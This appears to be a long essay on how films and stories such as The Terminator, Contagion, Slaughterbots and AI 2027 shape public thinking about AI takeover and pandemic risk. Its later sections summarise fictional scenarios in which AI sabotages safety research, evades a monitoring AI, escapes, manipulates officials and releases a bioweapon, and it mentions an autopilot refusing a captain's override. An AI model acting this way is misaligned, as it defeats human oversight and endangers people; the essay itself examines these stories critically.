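In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the international politics scholar Daniel Drezner argues that people look to fiction because human history contains few events that came close to ending the world, and even fewer in which the threat was a new technology instead of a plague. He was responding to the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had described part of the AI safety community as people who "saw Terminator too many times". Experts look to fiction too. When the investor Ian Hogarth warned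 about "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*, he compared it with research that makes viruses more dangerous, but he also mentioned *Jurassic Park*. Drezner is surprised only that people don't mention the Terminator more often.

Drezner attributes the habit to the availability heuristic, though he uses the term loosely. Tversky and Kahneman used it to describe how people judge the likelihood of an event, whereas he uses it to explain which example they think of first. His explanation could be right even if everyone who thought of Skynet dismissed an AI takeover as nonsense. It does bring out a difference between the two warnings. People who hear about a pandemic can remember 2020 and don't need *Contagion*, but they have no real AI takeover to remember, so telling them to forget Skynet may leave them with nothing to picture.

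The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 warning, also compared one of its disaster scenarios, "enfeeblement", to the Pixar cartoon *WALL-E* (2008). In this scenario, people come to depend completely on machines. The humans in the film can barely stand, because robots do everything for them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, uses the same film to explain the same idea. Entrepreneur's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, as saying that such dependence could make shutting the machines down "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible".

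*WALL-E* thus offers a way to talk about losing the ability to switch a machine off without bringing in a war. The ship's autopilot follows an old order not to return to Earth and won't let the captain override it. This is closer to the technical argument than *Terminator 2* is, because the audience knows what instruction the autopilot is following. But the film is a comedy, so a listener who thinks of it may not feel warned about extinction.

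Anna-Sophie Jürgens and Shao-Jie Jhou, who study science communication at the Australian National University, think familiar plots give a warning some of its force. Their article *From Jurassic Park to dreams of AI doom, pop culture shapes science* (2026) appeared in The Conversation and then in Stuff (2026). When the company Colossal Biosciences announced in 2021 that it would try to bring back the woolly mammoth, people immediately compared the plan to *Jurassic Park* (1993). Critics could borrow the film's complaint about scientists who never asked whether they should. Jürgens and Jhou accept that the warnings from Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton rest on technical and philosophical work, but think they "resonate so widely in part because they align with familiar cultural narratives". *What Masters of Horror Can Teach Us About AI*, an October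 2026 column in The American Conservative, also draws on a familiar story. It compares AI developers with Doctor Frankenstein, who also pressed on without knowing what he was making.

Jürgens and Jhou show that people use films to discuss new technologies, but they do not measure whether a warning spreads further when it resembles a film. skluug cites a closer case from an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord. Astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and in 1998 the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* showed similar objects heading for Earth. Ord says this publicity coincided with lasting support from both American parties for work on asteroid dangers. The films may have helped, but so may the real collision, which people had seen on the news. Nothing comparable had happened with AI when skluug wrote, and Ord doubted that other causes could repeat the success.

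### Correcting the details

The main objection is that any mention of *The Terminator* also brings to mind malice, consciousness and robot bodies. A listener who accepts the comparison may accept these too and worry about the wrong things. Defenders reply that correcting a few details is easier than teaching the whole idea to someone who has never thought about it.

Yglesias imagines a man at a party asking a stranger what he does. The stranger says he works on keeping highly intelligent computers from pursuing goals that would destroy humanity. The man asks whether he means like the Terminator. "Basically!" the stranger replies. He explains that he worries about a national defense system deciding that humanity is the threat, not about androids with shotguns, and recommends Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The stranger needs only one sentence to correct the comparison, and the man now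 understands roughly what the work is about.

Malice should be the easiest of the three to correct, since nobody in the films says that Skynet hates anyone. Consciousness is harder, because the T-800 says that Skynet becomes self-aware just before the attack. The robots are harder still, because they fill most of the running time and skluug's post, which discusses hatred and time travel at some length, hardly mentions them. Someone who thinks the danger lies in armed androids might support a ban on them and see no problem with connecting a program in a data centre to a power grid. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, describes a similar problem among American defence officials, who use stories like *The Terminator* to explain military AI. This may draw attention away from its duller uses in processing data and supporting decisions.

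Another of Jürgens and Jhou's examples suggests that a story can draw attention to a real risk even when experts have to correct much of it. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a fungus turns people into zombies. After it came out, scientists reported more public interest in fungal diseases. Experts explained that most fungi cannot tolerate the heat of the human body and that nobody needs to fear being bitten, but that a warming climate and the overuse of fungicides are helping fungi adapt to higher temperatures. People listened despite the zombies, though it helped that fungal infections already exist and that doctors treat them, which is not true of an AI takeover.

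Skluug argues that denying the resemblance is misleading and bad tactics. People find *The Terminator* silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, so a speaker who disowns the film and then describes the same outcome will sound confused or evasive. Recent warnings have made the resemblance harder to deny. In September 2026, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the odds of rogue AI destroying humanity in double digits. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" one of them wrote.

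Yglesias also quotes a BBC article in which researchers who saw little danger in AI complained about *The Terminator*. The article compared the film to *Jaws*, which left people with an exaggerated fear of sharks. He reasons that if complacent researchers dislike the film, worried ones should use it. But the complaints show only that these critics believe the film frightens people, and they may be wrong. Oddly, one side complains that the film makes people too afraid of AI, while the other complains that it makes them laugh. They could both be right about different audiences. The comparison might grip voters but make engineers stop listening, so it could win public support and still lose the people who build the systems.

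Neither writer tested any of this on an audience, and Yglesias isn't sure that public awareness matters much. His party conversation also depends on someone being there to make the correction. A reader who sees a metal skull above a headline and turns the page gets no explanation.

The ending of *Terminator 2* also needs correcting, because people who have seen only that film may think a few brave people with explosives could prevent an AI takeover. Sarah Connor believes she can prevent the war by destroying the laboratory where Skynet is being developed, and the film seems to prove her right. Yglesias prefers the next film, *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), because in it she has only delayed Skynet. He argues that the American military would have built it anyway for fear of falling behind Russia and China. Axios describes a similar problem in 2026, when any move to slow American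 AI companies risks giving China an advantage.

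## The view that both kinds of fiction mislead

Other critics would leave both kinds of film out of the discussion. They argue that screenwriters choose events to make a good film, so audiences can learn very little from a plot about what will happen. On this view, someone who finds *Contagion* believable and *The Terminator* silly has learned almost nothing about pandemics or AI from comparing them.

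### Treating a story as a case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who complained about journalists and the Terminator, gave this mistake its name. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. Yudkowsky made the full argument in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He writes that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first asked whether he meant something like the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

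These people did not believe the films. He points out that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997. But they talked as if the events had happened on another planet. If he said "Suppose we build a very smart AI", they asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They treated the film as a historical case and asked only whether history would repeat itself.

Yudkowsky once treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone argued that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, because Tunç Blumenthal, an advanced traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He could fairly say only that Vinge had chosen to write Tunç that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to any forecast.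 So a novel can hint at what a thoughtful author expects, but it adds no observation of the world.

Even a careful novelist has to leave out her uncertainty. If she has no idea which weapon would work against alien invaders, she still has to give the hero one, whereas a forecaster can say she doesn't know. Yudkowsky parodies a story that keeps the uncertainty, in which the hero, boarding an alien ship, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

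He thinks a film also does harm by determining what people discuss. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* thinks of robot armies and asks who will win, and is less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have or whether early decisions about its design would settle the outcome. When journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's 2001 film about a robot boy, their question left out every other possibility.

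This part of the argument is about habits of conversation, and Yudkowsky supports it with conversations he remembers. One of his readers later accused him of the same fault, complaining that a fictional dialogue he had written smuggled in evidence by misleading people about how well its refutations would hold up outside the story.

### The good-story bias

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on dangers to the whole of humanity. If films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, he argues, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He calls this the "good-story bias", and asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nobody to take its place. He writes that this may be much more probable than a war in which heroes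 beat an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch."

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. In 900 of 1,000 possible disasters, everyone dies before anyone can respond, and in the other 100, some people survive and fight back. If screenwriters make films about 1% of the first kind and half of the second, they make nine films without a fight and 50 with one. About 85% of the films then show a fight, although only 10% of the disasters included one. Someone who learned about disasters only from these films would greatly overestimate how often people can fight back.

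The plot of *The Terminator* depends on some people surviving. If an AI system hid its aims until it was certain to win and then killed everybody in one afternoon, the film would have little to show except ordinary life beforehand. James Cameron instead has the machines fight a war for decades and send one robot to kill one waitress, which gives the audience someone to hope for.

Outbreak films leave out different things. Their plots need a disease that spreads widely, kills quickly and comes to some sort of end within two hours. That excludes an outbreak that a careful nurse stops at the third patient, and a disease that kills a few more elderly people every winter for twenty years. Viewers may therefore overrate sudden global plagues and pay too little attention to slow epidemics and to the small outbreaks that health workers stop.

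Bostrom advises giving dull possibilities more credence and dramatic ones less. He thinks this might raise our estimate of the total risk of human extinction, since the dull possibilities include sudden ones that nobody makes films about. But he only supposes that the bias exists. He calls research on how people perceive risk "rather messy" and says the data on people's errors in estimating risks are ambiguous.

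Like the availability heuristic, the good-story bias implies that *The Terminator* should make a robot war seem more likely rather than sillier. H. G. Wells noticed the opposite effect in 1897, when he complained that if a writer put the sober probability of human extinction into a story, every reviewer in London would call it impossible. Whichever effect fiction has, people have no familiar story that would make a quiet takeover, without robots or war, feel real.

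### What each added detail costs

A story also has many more details than a forecast needs. The chance that two things both happen can never be greater than the chance of either alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one it includes. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the two countries would suspend relations and the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required both the suspension and an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the scenario easier to believe.

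The same thing can happen with a film. The figures below are made up, but any others would also shrink from row to row.

| The scenario so far | Chance of the new detail, given the rows above | Chance of the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back | | 10% |
| … and a military system leads the takeover | 30% | 3% |
| … and it begins with a nuclear war | 50% | 1.5% |
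| … and robots then hunt the survivors | 10% | 0.15% |
| … and some of the robots look human | 10% | 0.015% |

The bottom row, the film's scenario, is the easiest to picture but has only about one chance in 6,700. A person who feels that it is likely because it is vivid has made the forecasters' mistake. She would make the opposite mistake if she dismissed the warning about AI takeover because the film's scenario seemed ridiculous. Even if she is right to rule that scenario out entirely, the chance of some kind of takeover falls only from 10% to about 9.99%.

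Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he calls the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". A bit is the information in one even yes-or-no choice. Twenty such choices allow more than a million different futures, and a hundred allow about 10^30. Each bit of evidence for one of these futures doubles its odds. After 98 bits, its odds would be about one to four, and seven more bits would raise them to 32 to one, or 97%. Nearly all of the evidence is therefore needed to find out which futures deserve attention. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. Nobody has counted the bits in *The Matrix*, and he means the number as an illustration.

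Defenders of *The Terminator* can fairly reply that the two claims skluug takes from the film, about AI that is more powerful than people and has different goals, belong near the top of the table, so the arithmetic weakens them only a little. The arithmetic matters more if the listener adds the claims in the lower rows herself, which is likely when she remembers only the robot.

### What the 2018 workshops found

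The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, examined the question with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre based at Cambridge. Between May 2017 and May 2018 they held four workshops for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The Royal Society published the results in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018).

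The participants found that popular English-language stories about AI tend to give it a body, usually a human one, and to end in either paradise or catastrophe. Film-makers give AI a body because they need something to film, and because audiences sympathise more easily with a robot when a human actor plays it. Catastrophe suits a story better than paradise because very little happens in a perfect world. One researcher analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that films about AI kept returning to control and its loss.

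Studios narrow the choice further by preferring to fund films that resemble earlier successes, so the Terminator series was about to reach its sixth film 35 years after the first. News editors working to a deadline also choose familiar pictures, and in Britain many of them used the Terminator for articles about AI safety. In Japan, people most often use Doraemon, a plump and friendly robot cat, to represent an intelligent machine. The technology is much the same in both countries, so it can't easily explain this difference.

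According to the report, false fears could draw public debate away from problems that already exist, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. They could also lead governments to regulate too heavily, or to spend time on rules that nobody will need. Exaggerated hopes are also dangerous, since a government that expects only good from an industry may wait too long to regulate it. But some participants thought that fear had partly helped nuclear power, because it pushed engineers to take safety seriously.

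These are the considered opinions of well-informed people. The report describes itself as an account of the workshops, not a systematic review, and the participants did not test how a film changes an audience's beliefs. Its sponsors also wanted a particular result. The Royal Society's press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), said that popular culture must show AI in more varied ways "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". Four years before ChatGPT was released, the report judged many of the fears false because the machines in question seemed decades or centuries away.

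### Too much fear, or fear of the wrong thing

Critics of AI fiction have since developed these complaints into two opposing charges. An American law-journal article says that films make people too frightened of AI and so encourage bad laws. It argues that for decades audiences have watched computers and robots disobey, malfunction and kill, and that social science research suggests such stories leave them with a negative view of AI. People then propose pauses in AI development, legal moratoria, or a federal agency to license advanced systems. The article warns that a moratorium would be hard to lift, because people tend to stick with existing arrangements, and that licensing could stifle innovation and make the country less competitive. It recommends that policymakers allow for the influence of science fiction before they decide.

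That advice is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong. A river may be dangerous even if someone fears it because of a film about drowning. If a moratorium would be hard to lift, that counts against it whether or not films influenced its supporters. Fiction might also make some people too relaxed about AI, such as those who grew up with Doraemon, and by the same reasoning policymakers should correct for that too.

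The other criticism is that Skynet makes people afraid of the wrong thing. Simon Thorne, who teaches computing at Cardiff Metropolitan University, makes this case in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* (Thorne, 2026), published on the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru. The article begins with *Terminator 2* and argues that, as AI spreads through military decision-making, a machine can cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent if it is wrong and the people in charge trust it.

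He took an example from a recent report, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026). The American military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026 after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war". If the account is accurate, the chatbot had no goal that conflicted with its users' goals. An officer who had learned from films to watch for signs of rebellion would have seen none, and might not have thought to check the cargo.

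Others have made the same complaint without singling out *The Terminator*. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in the Guardian that policymakers worry too much about superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes work, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* says that extreme scenarios obscure nearer risks, and dismisses a "Hollywood-style war" partly because people could cut the machines' power or cooling. That argument works well against Skynet but less well against a system that people depend on too heavily to switch off.

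But people who bring up Skynet often go on to talk about weapons. The columnist Toby Shapshak's *Should AI be able to give a kill order?* (March 2026) opens with quotations from the Terminator films and moves straight to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Shapshak supports Anthropic's refusal to allow its AI in fully autonomous weapons, because the technology still makes things up and could make up a target. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* uses Skynet to call for laws that keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. In NPR's *Cineplexity* (2026), the presenter Scott Detrow connects the films with AI-controlled drones in the war in Ukraine.

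Detrow is joking, but Yudkowsky would recognise the reasoning, since the film cannot show what a real drone will do. As evidence about attention, though, these examples count against Thorne's charge. Skynet is an autonomous weapons system that a government trusted too much, so a person who remembers the plot can easily connect it to concerns about real autonomous weapons. The film misleads her about how the trust goes wrong, so she may expect a brilliant enemy and overlook the risk from a mediocre assistant. Shapshak made the connection with unreliable machines anyway, though a columnist with an argument to make may not be typical of the film's viewers.

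Both charges could be true. A film might frighten people into supporting a licensing agency for advanced AI but leave them unconcerned about a chatbot that reads cargo lists. It would then be more useful to ask which uses of AI people fear than whether they fear it too much or too little.

### Culprits, first cases and vaccines

The plots of outbreak fiction also depend on what makes a good story, although it is usually criticised less than robot-uprising fiction because its doctors and laboratories look realistic. These plots tend to include someone to blame, a hunt for the first case and a vaccine that ends the danger. If each of these occurred in half of all pandemics, independently of the others, only one pandemic in eight would have all three.

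Searching for a first case turns an epidemic into a detective story, and it can hurt real people. In the 1980s journalists and readers came to see Gaëtan Dugas, a Canadian flight attendant who died of AIDS, as the "Patient Zero" who had brought the disease to America. The story suited people who wanted the epidemic to have a beginning and someone to blame. In 2016 researchers compared old samples of the virus and found that it had been spreading in New York since about 1970, years before anyone could link Dugas to it. Dugas was one of many early patients.

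Fiction's focus on a single culprit could also distort plans against a deliberate pandemic. Thriller writers favour a lone attacker, as in *The Cobra Event*, because a hero can chase him. But the largest known biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union's, employed tens of thousands of people. Anyone who pictures only a lone attacker will think more about what an AI system might tell a stranger than about what a government's own scientists might do with one.

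*Contagion* ends with a vaccine and shortens the wait for it. But health workers ended the SARS epidemic of 2003 without a vaccine, by finding and isolating patients, and HIV still has no vaccine after more than forty years of research. A viewer who expects a vaccine to save everyone may care too little about the measures needed before one arrives, such as masks, clean indoor air and early detection.

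People also treat outbreak films as real cases. In *I Am Legend* (2007), an engineered measles virus wipes out most of humanity. According to the wiki article *Appeal to fiction*, anti-vaccination activists cited the film as a reason to be wary of vaccines, which are one of the main defences against pandemics. No vaccine causes the disaster in the film, and Akiva Goldsman, who co-wrote it, answered, "It's a movie. I made it up."

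Outbreak films still mislead less than robot films, because viewers can check them against real epidemics. Viewers therefore have reason to be more careful with *The Terminator*, but the lack of a real event to compare it with doesn't make the film's central danger any less likely.

### When an invented story is useful

An obvious objection is that nobody can prepare for an unprecedented event without imagining it. Health agencies and armies write scenarios for this purpose, and many resemble film outlines. *What we may learn* (Doherty and Giordano, 2020), a commentary on pandemic fiction, cites experiments from the University of California, Los Angeles, in which picturing the necessary steps helped people solve problems, but picturing a magical solution did not. Doherty and Giordano wonder whether more realistic pandemic films could improve planning, but say researchers still need to find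 out whether watching characters solve a problem works as well as rehearsing the steps oneself. Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, so a planning exercise can distort beliefs just as a film can.

A scenario differs from fictional evidence mostly in how people use it. Suppose a hospital manager imagines an epidemic that brings in 200 patients a day, each of whom stays for ten days. She would need 2,000 beds, and she has 1,400. If patients stayed for only seven days, 1,400 beds would be just enough, so a treatment that shortened each stay by three days would help as much as 600 extra beds. She learns this even if the epidemic never comes, and she hasn't claimed that it is likely. The scenario would become fictional evidence if she told the health minister to expect 200 patients a day because the exercise had used that number.

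A film has only one ending, and its audience cannot change its assumptions. The Royal Society report recommends using a range of credible scenarios to show what people don't know and how different decisions would change the result. A planner can also include the dull cases that Bostrom says films leave out, and a case in which everything she tries fails.

Using several scenarios also helps with the problem of added detail. Suppose a power company lets an AI system run part of the grid, and its engineers practise disconnecting it. The drill would be useful if the system resisted being shut down, if an intruder took control of it, or if it made bad decisions that people trusted. If the chances of these over the next ten years are 1%, 3% and 6%, and no two happen together, the drill has a 10% chance of being needed, and the engineers don't have to decide whether Skynet or Thorne's mistaken machine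 is the better guide. Although added detail makes any single story less likely, every further story that calls for the same drill makes the drill more worthwhile.

Films can supply some of these scenarios. *WEAPONIZED AI NARRATIVES* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, treats science fiction as "speculative modelling" and compares the risks it depicts with what existing autonomous weapons can do. Yudkowsky's questioners skipped this kind of comparison. Planners can skip it too, and critics accused President Clinton of doing so when he made biodefence policy after reading *The Cobra Event*.

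## The view that AI warnings need new stories

Because people compare AI warnings with stories anyway, some reformers would rather offer a better story than tell people to forget *The Terminator*. They disagree about what kind of story would be better. Some want hopeful stories, some want dull ones, and others have written disaster stories that they hope readers will find as believable as *Contagion*.

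### Hopeful stories and dull ones

The Future of Life Institute, whose staff kept finding the Terminator in articles about their work, pays for hopeful stories. Scientific American describes two of its contests. In the Worldbuilding Competition, multidisciplinary teams invent futures in which AI has turned out well. In one entry a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another AI programs argue for peace. The Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which the institute set up with several partners, awards prizes for television scripts. One winner is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, until the first murder in a generation unsettles the residents. The writer apparently needed conflict to create a plot, which fits the Royal Society's remark that very little happens in a perfect world.

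Javorsky, the institute's Futures director, says that people cannot reduce a risk or steer towards a good future if they can't imagine it. The two contests mostly help people imagine a good future. Someone who would happily live in that town has learned what to hope for, but not how an AI system might escape control or help a person cause a pandemic. Hopeful stories could replace the Terminator in that person's mind and leave them less worried than before.

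The argument for dull stories about AI comes from interviews in the summer of 2020, when researchers asked 25 scholars of AI, literature, media and other fields which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. The scholars mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001*. They thought the public hears either that AI will solve every problem or that it will ruin everyone. One wondered how people would feel about AI if their first story about it had been *WALL-E*. Another suggested replacing the word "AI" with "software" to see whether a story still makes sense.

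The scholars wanted more stories about small, ordinary benefits. One pointed out that AI already does useful work in farms, factories and postal sorting, which stories rarely cover. "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories," said another. The researchers recorded the scholars' beliefs about stories but did not test how audiences respond to them. Almost all the scholars thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, so they wanted new stories partly to draw attention away from the warning of an AI takeover. But people who give that warning later adopted one of the scholars' ideas, building stories out of forecasts.

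### *Slaughterbots*

Almost three years before those interviews, the Future of Life Institute had paid for a much darker story, *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film about bird-sized drones that find and kill people without a human operator. The AI researcher Stuart Russell wanted it to support the campaign against autonomous weapons. He told Crowder (2017) that little of his one-page outline survived. The production company came up with the opening, in which a chief executive presents the drone on stage like a new phone.

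In Business Insider's account, the executive points to his head and says, "You can target an evil ideology, right where it starts," while the audience applauds. The drones then fall into the wrong hands, and news bulletins report the spreading killings. Viewers have seen product launches and breaking news before, and these familiar scenes lend some credibility to a swarm of armed drones, which they have never seen. Mears's whiteboard has a similar effect in *Contagion*.

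The film leaves out nearly everything that makes people laugh at Skynet. No machine becomes conscious, hates anyone or disobeys an order. The drones do what their owners want, so the danger comes from people who misuse a tool, as in the warning about AI-enabled pandemics. The film also leaves out the scientists and officials who fight back in outbreak stories.

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objected within weeks. In an article that CNAS (2017) excerpted, he complained that the film's "slick production quality helps to gloss over its leaps of logic". He accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his list of four other assumptions, which he thought ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful":

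- Governments will mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody will have an effective defence.
- Governments will fail to keep the drones away from terrorists.
- Terrorists will be able to launch large coordinated attacks.

If each of the four claims had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would be true only one time in sixteen. Digital Trends quotes Russell as saying that the film shows the result of combining and militarising "technologies that we already have". But Scharre had already granted that point. Russell and three colleagues later wrote a longer reply, which Scharre called thoughtful when he answered it in IEEE Spectrum.

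Scharre's complaint applies to any story that uses this technique, because familiar scenes make an unfamiliar premise easier to accept whether or not it is sound. *Contagion* had epidemiologists to check its premise, and pandemics had happened before, but experts on autonomous weapons disagreed about the premise of *Slaughterbots*.

The institute announced in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) that the original film had been viewed over 70 million times. That is a large audience for a film about arms control, but a view count cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. No published study seems to have compared people's beliefs before and after watching the film.

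### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a team that included several forecasters published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how AI might take over. The team members were Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote each period in turn until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier, and the team credits him with the fun parts.

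The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Each system, from Agent-1 onwards, helps build the next. China steals Agent-2 and stays a few months behind. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work and circulate a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, mainly because a pause could let China take the lead. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and officials come to depend on its advice.

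AI 2027 takes the memo, the leak and the vote from procedural outbreak drama. Readers who know nothing about neural networks may well have sat in a meeting where everyone could see a problem and nobody wanted to accept the losses that stopping would bring. They can also follow the escalation, because at each stage somebody has an ordinary reason for going one step further. The scenario even includes an approval rating for OpenBrain, its fictional AI company, which 60% of the public dislikes.

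The new stories leave out the sudden awakening, the humanoid killer, the long war and the hero. Robots still appear, but most of them build factories. People hand over control to the AI because it is the best adviser they have ever had, and they never panic and try to shut it down as Skynet's operators do. The last month in which they could plausibly have kept control falls in a cheerful holiday season.

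Yudkowsky had complained that a novelist must leave out her uncertainty. *AI 2027* put its uncertainty in boxes beside the story. It warned in one box that AI could improve up to five times more slowly or quickly than in the story, and in another it compared guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also included a second ending, in which people slow down and stay in control. A hurried reader can skip all of this and remember only that AI kills everyone.

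Exact dates also carry a risk, because if 2027 passes quietly, people will be able to mock the scenario as they mock Skynet's 1997 date. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland defends the detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when each is unlikely. *AI 2027* is also meant to let readers check years later who was right, which nobody can do with a film that names no dates. Kokotajlo had already tried this in 2021 with a rougher scenario that correctly predicted, among other things, American controls on chip exports.

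### When the AI uses a disease

Yudkowsky, whose 2007 essay warned against treating fiction as evidence, later wrote a disaster story. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he published with Nate Soares in September 2025, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its middle third is a story about Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. Alexander retells the story in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

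Galvanic sets Sable to work on hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours, with a smaller AI watching it. Sable finds a way of thinking that the safeguards don't detect, and arranges for its aims to carry over into the version Galvanic sells. Copies of that version escape, steal money and recruit people. Sable could not survive if everyone died, because nobody would be left to maintain its computers. It therefore releases a disease that seems at first like a mild cold and later causes cancer. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, AI researchers are its first targets. People give Sable enormous computing power to find treatments, and let AI do the jobs of people who are sick. The disease keeps changing, so they keep needing Sable. Once Sable can run the world's machinery alone, it no longer needs people.

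The disease in *AI 2027* comes at the end. By 2030 the robots can keep the AI running, and humans occupy land it wants. The AI releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed before they kill, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

Both plots therefore contain a takeover and a deliberate pandemic, with an AI in place of the human attacker. This answers two of the objections that *The Terminator* invites. Soldiers can't shoot a disease as they could a robot, and readers already know that diseases have killed millions. But it doesn't show that an AI would want to kill people. The disease is also an added detail, so the combined plot can't be more likely than an AI takeover of any kind, however frightening a reader finds pandemics. The disease could raise her estimate of a takeover only by persuading her that an AI is more likely to win than she thought. The combined plot also raises the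 same doubt as the pandemic warning, about how hard it would be to make such a disease.

The Sable story comes closest to *Contagion*. Most people in it would think they were living through an outbreak, with waves of illness and a race for a cure. Sable has the role of Ally Hextall, the scientist whose vaccine ends the film's pandemic. Anyone who relied on the familiar storyline would be grateful to whoever supplied the cure and see no reason to suspect them.

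*AI 2027* also includes the ordinary pandemic warning, and uses it to explain why nobody listens to the warning about the AI itself. In July 2027 outside testers find that OpenBrain's new public model could be dangerously good at helping amateurs make a biological weapon. The company's safeguards hold, and no attack follows. By December people remember the scare as fearmongering, and they dismiss those who now warn that the AI is gathering power. This may trouble readers who hope that the more believable warning will prepare the public for the stranger one, because a false alarm about one could discredit the other if people hear both from the same speakers.

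### Whether a better story is evidence

Alexander thinks a story about superintelligence should resemble "The Martian rather than Star Wars", meaning that everything should seem normal once the reader accepts the technology. He thinks *AI 2027* manages this and the Sable story doesn't. The Sable story depends on an invented technique that makes the AI much cleverer when it runs on more chips, and Alexander suspects its writers added the technique to get the sudden danger they expect. The story then moves on to hacking, stolen cryptocurrency and people in love with a chatbot, and each twist gives readers another chance to decide that the whole thing is crazy. Alexander is comparing a rival's story with his own, but readers can check his complaint about the technique.

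AI in Context, a video project of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a film of *AI 2027* in 2025 and then retold the Sable story in a film of about 40 minutes. Its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain the changes. The film's Sable reasons in words, as current systems do, and works as many separate copies instead of one vast mind. The film-makers wanted to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough. 80,000 Hours' accompanying page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists sources for the plot's main steps and links to critics of the book. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, shown in cinemas in 2025, has a more traditional AI that tries to seize the world's nuclear missiles.

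Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate work with AI, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that better technical details don't make a story empirical evidence. They had expected a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence, but found "vague theoretical arguments", parables, and a story that fills one of its three parts.

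Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede the point about the story. On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that every detail is a chance to be wrong, and that the arguments in the first part of the book "are what ultimately carry the case". They offer Sable as one of many routes to the same outcome, and say that a hundred such stories would be more convincing. But if each story had one chance in 10,000 of coming true, and no two could both happen, a hundred would cover only 1% of the possible futures. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nearly all the rest also end badly, but only their general argument could establish that, because a writer can give a story any ending.

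They also say that some people find the danger "feels a lot more real" once they imagine a particular path to it. That is a good reason to write a story, but the feeling would be just as strong if the argument were wrong. A careful reader would have to reread the first part of the book and ask whether it persuades her without the story about Sable.

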